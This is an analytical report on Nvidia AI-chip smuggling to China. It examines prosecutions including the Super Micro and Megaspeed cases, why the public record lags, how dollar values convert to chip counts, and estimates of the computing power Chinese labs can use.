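| Case | Shipments or orders | Announced | Months since first | Months since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
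| Florida | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 13 | 10 |
| Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 | 7 |
| Thailand | First order October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 | Not known |
| California | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | 33 to 45 | At least 21 |

The California range is wide because prosecutors gave only years for the shipments. They gave months for the payments, saying that the defendant's company, EarthMade Computer, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The grand jury indicted the owner on September 29, 2026, and the court unsealed the charges after the arrest two days later, according to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). Almost all of the delay therefore came before the indictment.

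The start dates are also debatable. Prosecutors date the Florida conspiracy to September 2023, 13 months before the exports they describe. In Gatekeeper, the complaint against one defendant covers a period starting in November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase. The table uses the dates of shipments or orders because a conspiracy can exist for months before any chips move.

The shortest delays may be partly due to luck. In Gatekeeper, investigators caught a shipment early, then received information about a warehouse while the chips were still there. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who works on export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. At that pace, prosecutors may not announce a case about chips smuggled in late 2026 until 2028 or later.

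Newer chips are therefore likely to be missing from the public record. None of the chip models named in these four cases belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but this does not show that Chinese laboratories lack them. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed US official said DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

### Turning dollars into chips

Prosecutors often give a value instead of a chip count. The usual way to convert one to the other is to assume a price. At $30,000 a chip, Gatekeeper's $160 million would buy

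160,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 5,300 chips.

Court documents provide a rare check on this method. According to Hsu's plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China, he initially agreed to buy over 7,000 chips for around $160 million, or about $22,900 each. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip therefore undercounts the chips in this deal by about a quarter.

Hsu paid less because he bought baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, rather than complete servers. He first bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. With eight chips on each, that is 480 chips at $22,500 each. A later order of 300 baseboards, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, cost $55.6 million, or about $23,200 a chip. If the H100s cost the same as before, the H200s cost about $23,500 each, only 4% more despite their faster memory.

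A complete server costs more per chip because it also includes ordinary processors, memory, storage and cooling. In the California case, EarthMade's owner allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each held eight AI chips, the price was about $35,200 a chip.

| Price used | Per chip | Chips for $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, first purchase | $22,500 | 7,100 |
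| Gatekeeper, whole agreement | $22,900 | 7,000 |
| Thailand servers, if eight chips each | $28,300 | 5,600 |
| Simple assumption | $30,000 | 5,300 |
| California servers, if eight chips each | $35,200 | 4,500 |

Using server prices therefore lowers the Gatekeeper estimate by more than a third. Server prices are the right ones for the California case, where $300 million works out to about 8,500 chips. That figure assumes eight chips per server and would be half as large with four. Prosecutors also haven't named the chip model, and an A100 has less than a third of the H100's processing performance.

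The Florida case shows that assuming a standard price per chip can produce badly wrong estimates for older chips. At $30,000 each, 400 A100s would have cost $12 million, about three times the $3.89 million the conspirators allegedly received from China. Dividing $3.89 million by $30,000 would give only about 130 chips. Payments are also a poor guide to prices, because some of the money may have been for the exports that agents stopped, or the buyers may have paid in other ways.

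Even an accurate conversion from dollars to chips can overstate how many arrived, because it counts every chip in the deal. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China, enough for about 2,200 chips at the average price. The United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so some of the chips that buyers paid for never arrived. The Wire China traces one complete delivery, the 480 H100s from the first purchase, which travelled through Singapore to Hong Kong. A reasonable minimum for Gatekeeper is therefore 480 chips delivered, out of 7,000 planned.

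Seven thousand chips is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that leading American companies use, but more than three times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3. If a single Chinese laboratory had received everything in the Gatekeeper agreement, it would have had enough hardware for a serious training run. The announcements of the Florida and Gatekeeper cases don't name any leading Chinese laboratory as a buyer, so they are evidence about the supply of smuggled chips but not about which laboratories used them to train models.

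### Penalties for equipment and design software

BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled semiconductor technology in the 12 months to May 2026, Gerut reported. Most of that was for violations that didn't involve AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, received a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for illegally shipping equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay $95 million after its employees transferred restricted technology to a Chinese university.

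Together the two cases account for

252 + 95 = $347 million,

or about 83% of the total. At most $73 million is left for everything else, including AI chips.

Equipment and design software can help China make its own chips, but the effect on AI laboratories may take years to appear and depends on how well Chinese factories use them. A smuggled H100 is useful as soon as it is installed. A tracker that combined equipment and software with smuggled chips would show a surge in February 2026, even though the Applied Materials shipments gave laboratories no Nvidia chips.

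Penalties are also a poor measure of how much technology reached China. They are better evidence of how seriously the government treats violations. Applied Materials' penalty was exactly twice the $126 million value of its equipment, and the defendants in the Thailand case could go to prison over orders that delivered nothing.

### Why there are more cases

Prosecutors announced the Florida and Gatekeeper cases within three weeks of each other, then the Thailand and Super Micro cases in March 2026 and the California case in October. These cases could mean that smuggling is growing, that the government is looking harder for it, or that old investigations are finishing.

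The last explanation can produce a sharp rise by itself. Suppose smuggling began in 2023 and stayed level, and investigators eventually uncover four schemes from each year. One of the four becomes public after one year, another after two, and the remaining two after three.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes investigators will eventually uncover | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cases announced that year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
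| Schemes from that year known by the end of 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The number of announced cases doubles every year although smuggling hasn't changed. Sorting the same cases by shipment date instead makes smuggling look as if it has almost stopped. Shipment dates are still better for comparing years, but the counts for the latest two or three years will always look too low.

The four cases fit this pattern fairly well. The California case, announced last, involves some of the oldest shipments, while the Florida and Gatekeeper cases involve newer ones. With so few cases, the order could easily be chance.

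The government also appears to be looking harder for violations. Congress gave BIS new enforcement positions and an extra $44 million to fight illegal technology exports, and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That implies BIS now has about 540 positions to police American technology worldwide.

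The Wire China describes a steady exodus of staff from BIS since the start of 2025 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress. The requested money may let BIS hire more investigators than have left, but the new hires will take time to learn the work.

BIS's headcount is only part of the government's enforcement capacity. Homeland Security Investigations and a Pentagon investigative service worked on the Florida case, and the FBI joined BIS on Gatekeeper and the California case. Rybicki says anything connected to China is now the top priority for enforcement. If agencies move investigators from other work to chip cases, the number of cases can rise without new hiring.

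Smuggling itself may have grown too. Two accounts explain why people smuggle, though neither shows whether it has increased. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors unofficial chip sales, told Gerut that export controls had made advanced chips scarce and that "the money is just too good." Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy believes many smugglers are opportunists, such as traders who discover that reselling chips pays better than their normal business.

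The share of checks that find a violation would be a better measure of smuggling than the number of cases. If BIS found 50 violations in 500 checks one year and 80 in 1,000 the next, the count would rise by 60% while the rate fell from 10% to 8%. The rate would still mislead if agents became better at choosing whom to check. Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would encourage people to report export violations. If it works, the extra tips will lead to more cases even without more smuggling.

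### Who checks the buyers

Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build or supply servers, so it often doesn't deal with the final customer. In Gatekeeper, Hsu's company bought from Lenovo, which it first told that the chips were for a US user and later that they were for an AI company in Thailand. The Wire China found nothing in the court documents to suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork, and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities.

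A sale inside the United States normally needs no export licence, so the seller's check on the buyer may be the last before the chips reach a port. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had acquired Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Not all such deals are illegal, but each makes the final user harder to identify.

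Critics disagree about how much Nvidia is to blame. Thomas argues the whole industry's compliance culture has fallen behind the risks. Grunewald says Nvidia could do everything right and its chips could still be smuggled if a server company is careless, and asks whether Lenovo should have checked more thoroughly. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, also wants better checks but thinks stopping all smuggling would cost too much.

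Nvidia replies that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to follow the export rules, and that its own checks have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It also argues that building a data center from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense, because the systems are complex and Nvidia won't support or repair them.

The first part of this reply has some support. In the Thailand case, a company's checks stopped a $170 million order, though the company is unnamed and may not have been Nvidia. The argument about data centers is less convincing. A large cluster is harder to keep running without repairs, but Gatekeeper's buyers still sent more than $50 million for chips they must have known came without support. Heim thinks shipments of this size are too small for frontier development but could be useful to research institutes or military users with smaller clusters.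 Nvidia disputes the military use, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces.

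## The Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations

The largest AI chip case to date involves much more hardware than the small clusters Heim had in mind. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China through a company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. In December, they also charged a Chinese businessman and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024.

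### Orders through a company in Southeast Asia

Two of the three men worked for Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in Taiwan. The third, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had an export licence.

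According to the release, Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers, which is what the men planned to divert rather than what arrived. The $510 million is a minimum because it covers only about three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States.

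The release doesn't give the number of chips, but server prices from the smaller cases allow a rough estimate, assuming eight chips per server.

| Price per chip | Chips for $510 million | Chips for $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $28,300 (Thailand case) | 18,000 | 88,000 |
| $35,200 (California case) | 14,500 | 71,000 |
| $50,000 (a guess for newer chips) | 10,200 | 50,000 |

Even the lowest figure is about five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. But prosecutors haven't shown that a single buyer got all the chips, and several buyers with a few hundred servers each could not have pooled them for one training run.

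Sun is the only one of the three men who has been convicted. He signed a plea agreement in September 2026 (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*) and pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how much hardware reached China or what Liaw knew.

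### Dummy servers

Super Micro had a compliance team whose job was to catch this kind of sale. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived it by placing thousands of non-working copies of the servers where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping its purchases, after the real servers had already left for China. Some of the copies were in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025.

The men allegedly reused some of the dummies when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to replace their labels and serial number stickers, and putting them back into Super Micro's boxes.

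An inspector who counted the boxes and read the serial numbers could have concluded that the servers were real. To be confident, an inspector would have to switch on a sample of them. The share of inspections that find a violation is therefore a less reliable measure of smuggling than it appears, because the best-organized smugglers may be the most likely to pass.

Pressure from inside the company also weakened its checks. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), the later indictment alleges that Liaw pushed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review". Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Its explanation is plausible, but less convincing because one of the three sat on its board.

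### Megaspeed, from suspicion to indictment

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave the official account of the Megaspeed inquiry in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarizes the statement. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed its former head. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

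| Event | When it happened | When US officials confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts investigating Megaspeed | 2024 | November 2026 |
| Super Micro suspends dealings with Megaspeed | February 2025 | December 2026 |
| At least $510 million of servers go to China through Company-1 (alleged) | April to May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | May 2025 | November 2026 |
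| Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; agents visit | June 2025 | November 2026 |

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier indictment and can add defendants or allegations. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Liaw, Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors say Shao paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and organized their shipment to China. Each man faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). Shao is also a fugitive.

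The indictment alleges that the men got around Super Micro's suspension of Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest of the release and press coverage, reports that Sun told Liaw Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

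At eight chips each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips. Some of the servers had Blackwell chips, according to Farrell, whereas prosecutors named only older chips in the four smaller cases. This is the first sign in these prosecutions that smugglers sought Nvidia's newer generation, but an order doesn't establish that the servers were delivered, and the allegation comes about 20 months after the events.

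In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers. At eight chips each, they would hold 2,048 chips, the same number DeepSeek used for V3. If the allegation is true, a senior person at one of Nvidia's largest server builders solicited business from a man he knew was buying for Megaspeed, despite Nvidia's ban.

Company-1 in the indictment is probably a different business from Megaspeed, because Super Micro was still auditing Company-1's purchases in August 2025, six months after suspending Megaspeed. The indictment therefore doesn't show that Megaspeed received $2.5 billion worth of servers, and a tracker should record the Japanese order separately from that amount.

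Prosecutors describe one of the customers in China as a conglomerate with ties to the military. Press accounts of the indictment don't identify any AI laboratory among the buyers, so the case can't be used to explain any particular model's capabilities.

### Did the Commerce Department drop the inquiry?

Reports in November 2026 alleged that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The department replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate.

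The joint statement partly counters the accusation by showing that Commerce opened a case, requested records and sent agents to Singapore. Attorney General Todd Blanche also said in December that the investigation behind the new charges had been running for more than a year, so some federal work continued after the June visit.

But the statement doesn't rule out interference. Commerce has to leave criminal charges to the Justice Department, so its work would have slowed after June 2025 whether or not Nvidia's lawyer had called. The two explanations would leave different records. In an ordinary handover, Commerce would have referred the case before the call or for unrelated reasons, and its agents would have kept helping prosecutors. If the call came first and agents were then told to stop, the critics would have a strong case. The public timeline gives only months, not exact dates, and comes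 partly from Commerce.

The dispute matters for tracking because officials' decisions affect which cases become public. If companies can persuade the department to drop inquiries, the number of public cases will partly reflect how much influence suspects and suppliers have with officials.

The departments said in the statement that they "don't typically comment on ongoing investigations". They made an exception after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair, reportedly with the former head of Megaspeed, and Megaspeed became front-page news. Without that coverage, officials might not have confirmed the 2024 inquiry until the December indictment, or even then.

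### Diversion, rental and false papers

News reports about Megaspeed often run together three kinds of conduct that have different legal consequences and say different things about China's computing power.

| Conduct | Status in these cases | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping servers to China | Alleged; Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracy | Needed a licence, which nobody had |
| Keeping chips abroad and renting them to Chinese companies | Not part of the reported charges | The rental needed no licence before November 19, 2026 |
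| Lying about who the buyer was | Alleged: false documents, front companies and dummy servers | Criminal when it conceals an unlicensed export or deceives the government |

Megaspeed sells cloud computing, so Chinese customers could have used its chips without the chips entering China. Such a rental would have been lawful in 2025. But selling the chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad already required a licence, so the legality of sales to Megaspeed depends partly on who really owned it.

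In the December indictment, prosecutors wrote that Megaspeed claims to sell lawful cloud services but "also facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, Gulf News reported. The word "also" allows for a real cloud business alongside the alleged smuggling. Counting all of Megaspeed's chips as smuggled would therefore overstate diversion, but leaving them all out would miss chips that Chinese companies may have been using anyway.

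False papers are weaker evidence of where a chip ended up. A buyer may use a front company because the goods are going to China, or because a supplier has refused to sell to it. Super Micro's suspension and Nvidia's "no sell" list were company decisions, and evading them is not by itself an export violation. In the Japanese order, the alleged lie shows that Megaspeed was the hidden buyer. Prosecutors still have to prove that the servers went to China, or that the men intended them to go there.

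### What Nvidia, Megaspeed and their critics say

Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang also argued that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and the company says it is cooperating.

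The March case supports his argument about distance, because Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which sold to Company-1, and the servers allegedly went to China only after that. The lack of evidence of diversion is less reassuring. Coverage linked from Oreskovic's article reports Huang as saying that Nvidia cut off Megaspeed because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. If Nvidia couldn't look inside those boxes, its lack of evidence doesn't show that the chips were there. Nvidia has since told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it will file its quarterly report late while it examines possible export control violations.

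Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", has procedures for following US export rules, and is carrying out an internal investigation. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

Singapore's government said earlier that it doesn't condone such evasion, and its authorities have since gone further. Huang testified that he learned they had detained Megaspeed's former head, whom US prosecutors have not charged. The detention shows that investigators were interested in the former head, but it doesn't show what they found.

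Members of Congress from both parties want stricter controls, and some doubt that Nvidia's own checks are adequate. One senator accused the Commerce Department of failing to stem the flow of AI chips to China. The alleged $510 million in shipments over three weeks makes that criticism hard to dismiss. But more licence requirements would not have been enough, since the shipments already needed licences and the smugglers ignored the requirement.

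### Why the absence of a case says little

The first charges that named Megaspeed came 23 to 35 months after the Commerce inquiry began, depending on when in 2024 the inquiry started. For most of that time, a search of court records would have found nothing against the company.

The public record also understated the total. At the end of 2025, the Florida and Gatekeeper cases together involved about $164 million in exports, including failed attempts. More than three times that amount had allegedly gone to China through Company-1 in three weeks of spring 2025.

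A short calculation shows how little to conclude from silence. Let p be the probability that a large smuggling scheme exists, and q the chance that such a scheme would have led to a public case by now. If there is no case, the probability becomes

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

None of the schemes described here or among the smaller prosecutions became public within a year of its first shipment or order, and schemes that investigators never find would lower q further. If q is 5% after one year, a starting probability of 50% should fall only to 49%. If q rises to 50% after three years, which is a guess, the probability falls to 33%. The absence of public reports is therefore some evidence against illegal shipments in 2023 but almost none against shipments in 2026.

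Journalists can report suspected smuggling before prosecutors bring charges. The New York Times published an article about Megaspeed's former head in October 2025, 14 months before the indictment, with a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Such reports are weaker evidence than a guilty plea, and some will turn out to be wrong, so a tracker should list them as suspected cases and leave them out of its totals. It should mark the amount of smuggling in the latest two years as unknown, not zero.

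## Estimating the computing power Chinese labs can use

Criminal cases reveal only part of one supply of chips. Chinese companies also import chips lawfully, buy Chinese-made ones and rent others abroad. To add these together, analysts convert every chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 2.5 and one of the weaker H20s as 0.15. The sum is

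usable computing power = lawful imports + Chinese-made chips + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − chips that are idle or unsuited to training

### The sum at the end of 2025

The table's figures for imports, Chinese-made chips and rentals come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses Epoch AI's sales data and company reports. The smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

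| H100-equivalents | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 1,845,000 | 3,050,000 | 5,070,000 |
| Less chips poorly suited to training | 805,000 | 1,149,000 | 0 |
| Left for training | 1,040,000 | 1,901,000 | 5,070,000 |

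The low and high totals would each be right only if all four central estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the likely range is narrower, roughly 2.4 to 4.3 million. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million almost exactly matches the sums of the four low and four high estimates, so it is probably too wide for its stated 90% confidence.

Smuggling contributes most to the uncertainty, with a range 1.3 million wide. The range for rentals is almost as wide, at 1.2 million, and is based on thinner evidence. The two estimates may also overlap, because both could include a chip that has gone missing from a Malaysian data center.

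A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This provides a rough check on the table's totals, which are 1.4 million for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips, and 2.0 million with smuggled chips included.

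China as a whole had less computing power than Google, which owned about 5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese AI labs also have to share China's total with every other user of AI chips, from banks to video apps.

### Licensed, stored and delivered H200s

About 1.5 million H20s made up almost half of the lawful imports up to 2025. In 2026 attention moved to the much faster H200, which is counted as equivalent to one H100. Washington began licensing H200 sales to China, but far fewer chips arrived than the licenses allowed.

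| Stage | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington | Up to 1 million | Ten companies, each with an allowance of up to 100,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | Two anonymous sources |
| Beijing's planned approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report in July |
| Sold from late July to late October | 80,000 to 100,000 | Nvidia's revenue, divided by a price |
| Received on the mainland | Tens of thousands | About 10,000 each for several companies |

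*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports both the allowance and a requirement that most of each company's chips stay outside the mainland. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

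The figure for the Hong Kong stockpile comes from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $23,500 to $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $14 billion to $18 billion, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales yet, intermediaries may have bought chips elsewhere, or the sources may be wrong about the number.

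If the stockpile exists, Beijing could add more computing power by releasing it than China lawfully imported through the end of 2025. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but she did not explain why.

Weaker chips could matter as much. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. If each card matches the H20's processing performance, they would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate relies on a guess about the card's speed and assumes that all the cards ordered are delivered.

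### Why memory limits Huawei

Huawei supplies most of the AI computing power that comes from Chinese-made chips. Its Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the table. Alibaba's chip business is second with about 70,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year. The Hudson Institute cites a much lower estimate for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

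An AI chip's two main parts are a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. HBM consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of tiny wires. With slower memory, the logic die is idle much of the time, particularly when a model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token.

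Huawei can get enough logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could produce millions a month with less than half of its advanced capacity. HBM is scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for

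13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

before allowing for faulty ones. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

Epoch estimates that of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 production, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

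SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it relied on Chinese HBM. By then the memory shortage will have eased, and the slower speed of Huawei's chips will account for more of the gap.

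Rated speeds also overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of each chip. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, but its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

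The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The average listing offered about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as separate cards, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Combining this with press reports, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

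That figure is out of date because it covers only 2024 and predates the Super Micro case. Epoch's April 2026 estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents has largely replaced it. Epoch bases its estimate on both steps of smuggling, getting chips out of the lawful supply chain and selling them in China.

Epoch's supply-side estimate starts with the chips that smugglers diverted, according to indictments and journalists. These total about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters detect 25% of smuggled chips, so it multiplies the reduced total by four to include undetected schemes, which gives 530,000 H100-equivalents.

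The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch bases this rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and uses a range of 10% to 80%. At 10%, the supply-side estimate would rise to about 1.3 million, and at 80% it would fall to about 170,000. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for 89% of the computing power on the list. Epoch assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case reached China, but prosecutors have valued those shipments at only $510 million.

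For the resale side, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. Reporters who interviewed dealers found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch's range for that year is 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips, and it assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024.

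Extending this method through 2025 and converting the result to H100-equivalents gives 700,000. This agrees fairly well with the supply-side estimates, but Epoch took the 2024 ranges from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also based its estimate of 452,000 on CNAS's figure. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

Trade statistics are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 chips at the California case's price of $35,200 each. Smuggling is one explanation, but the two countries could also record the same goods differently if they travelled through a third place. The difference would also exclude any servers that smugglers declared as something else.

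C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced chips through six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips the documents explicitly mention and concluded that its total almost certainly understates the true volume. Seizure figures have the same limitation because they exclude the chips that smugglers delivered.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk reached its estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents by adding sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia to known projects such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. It then multiplied the total to allow for rentals nobody has found. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

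Cloud providers have plenty of compute to rent out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available. Chinese customers would need to rent 11% of this available compute to reach ChinaTalk's central estimate and 20% to reach its high estimate.

Chips that train a model together exchange data mostly within their own data center, so the customer can be far away. The delay in sending data to distant sites is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. It quotes an export lawyer, Dan Fisher-Owens, who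 thinks the training may have taken place abroad. The article doesn't describe the signs, so it is better evidence that large-scale training abroad is plausible than that every leading lab has done it.

Rentals may have grown quickly in 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center sales in a year. At about $40,000 for a B300, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or roughly 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese customers would have used a third of them, rentals would have doubled. But the forecast concerns future demand, and it presumably includes sales to buyers with no Chinese customers.

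### What 2026 added

The additions for 2026 are less certain than the stock at the end of 2025. The table uses Epoch's estimated 2025 smuggling rate for 2026 as well, although the recent prosecutions may have slowed smuggling.

| H100-equivalents added in 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei chips | 155,000 | 880,000 | 1,400,000 |
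| Smuggled chips | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,289,000 |
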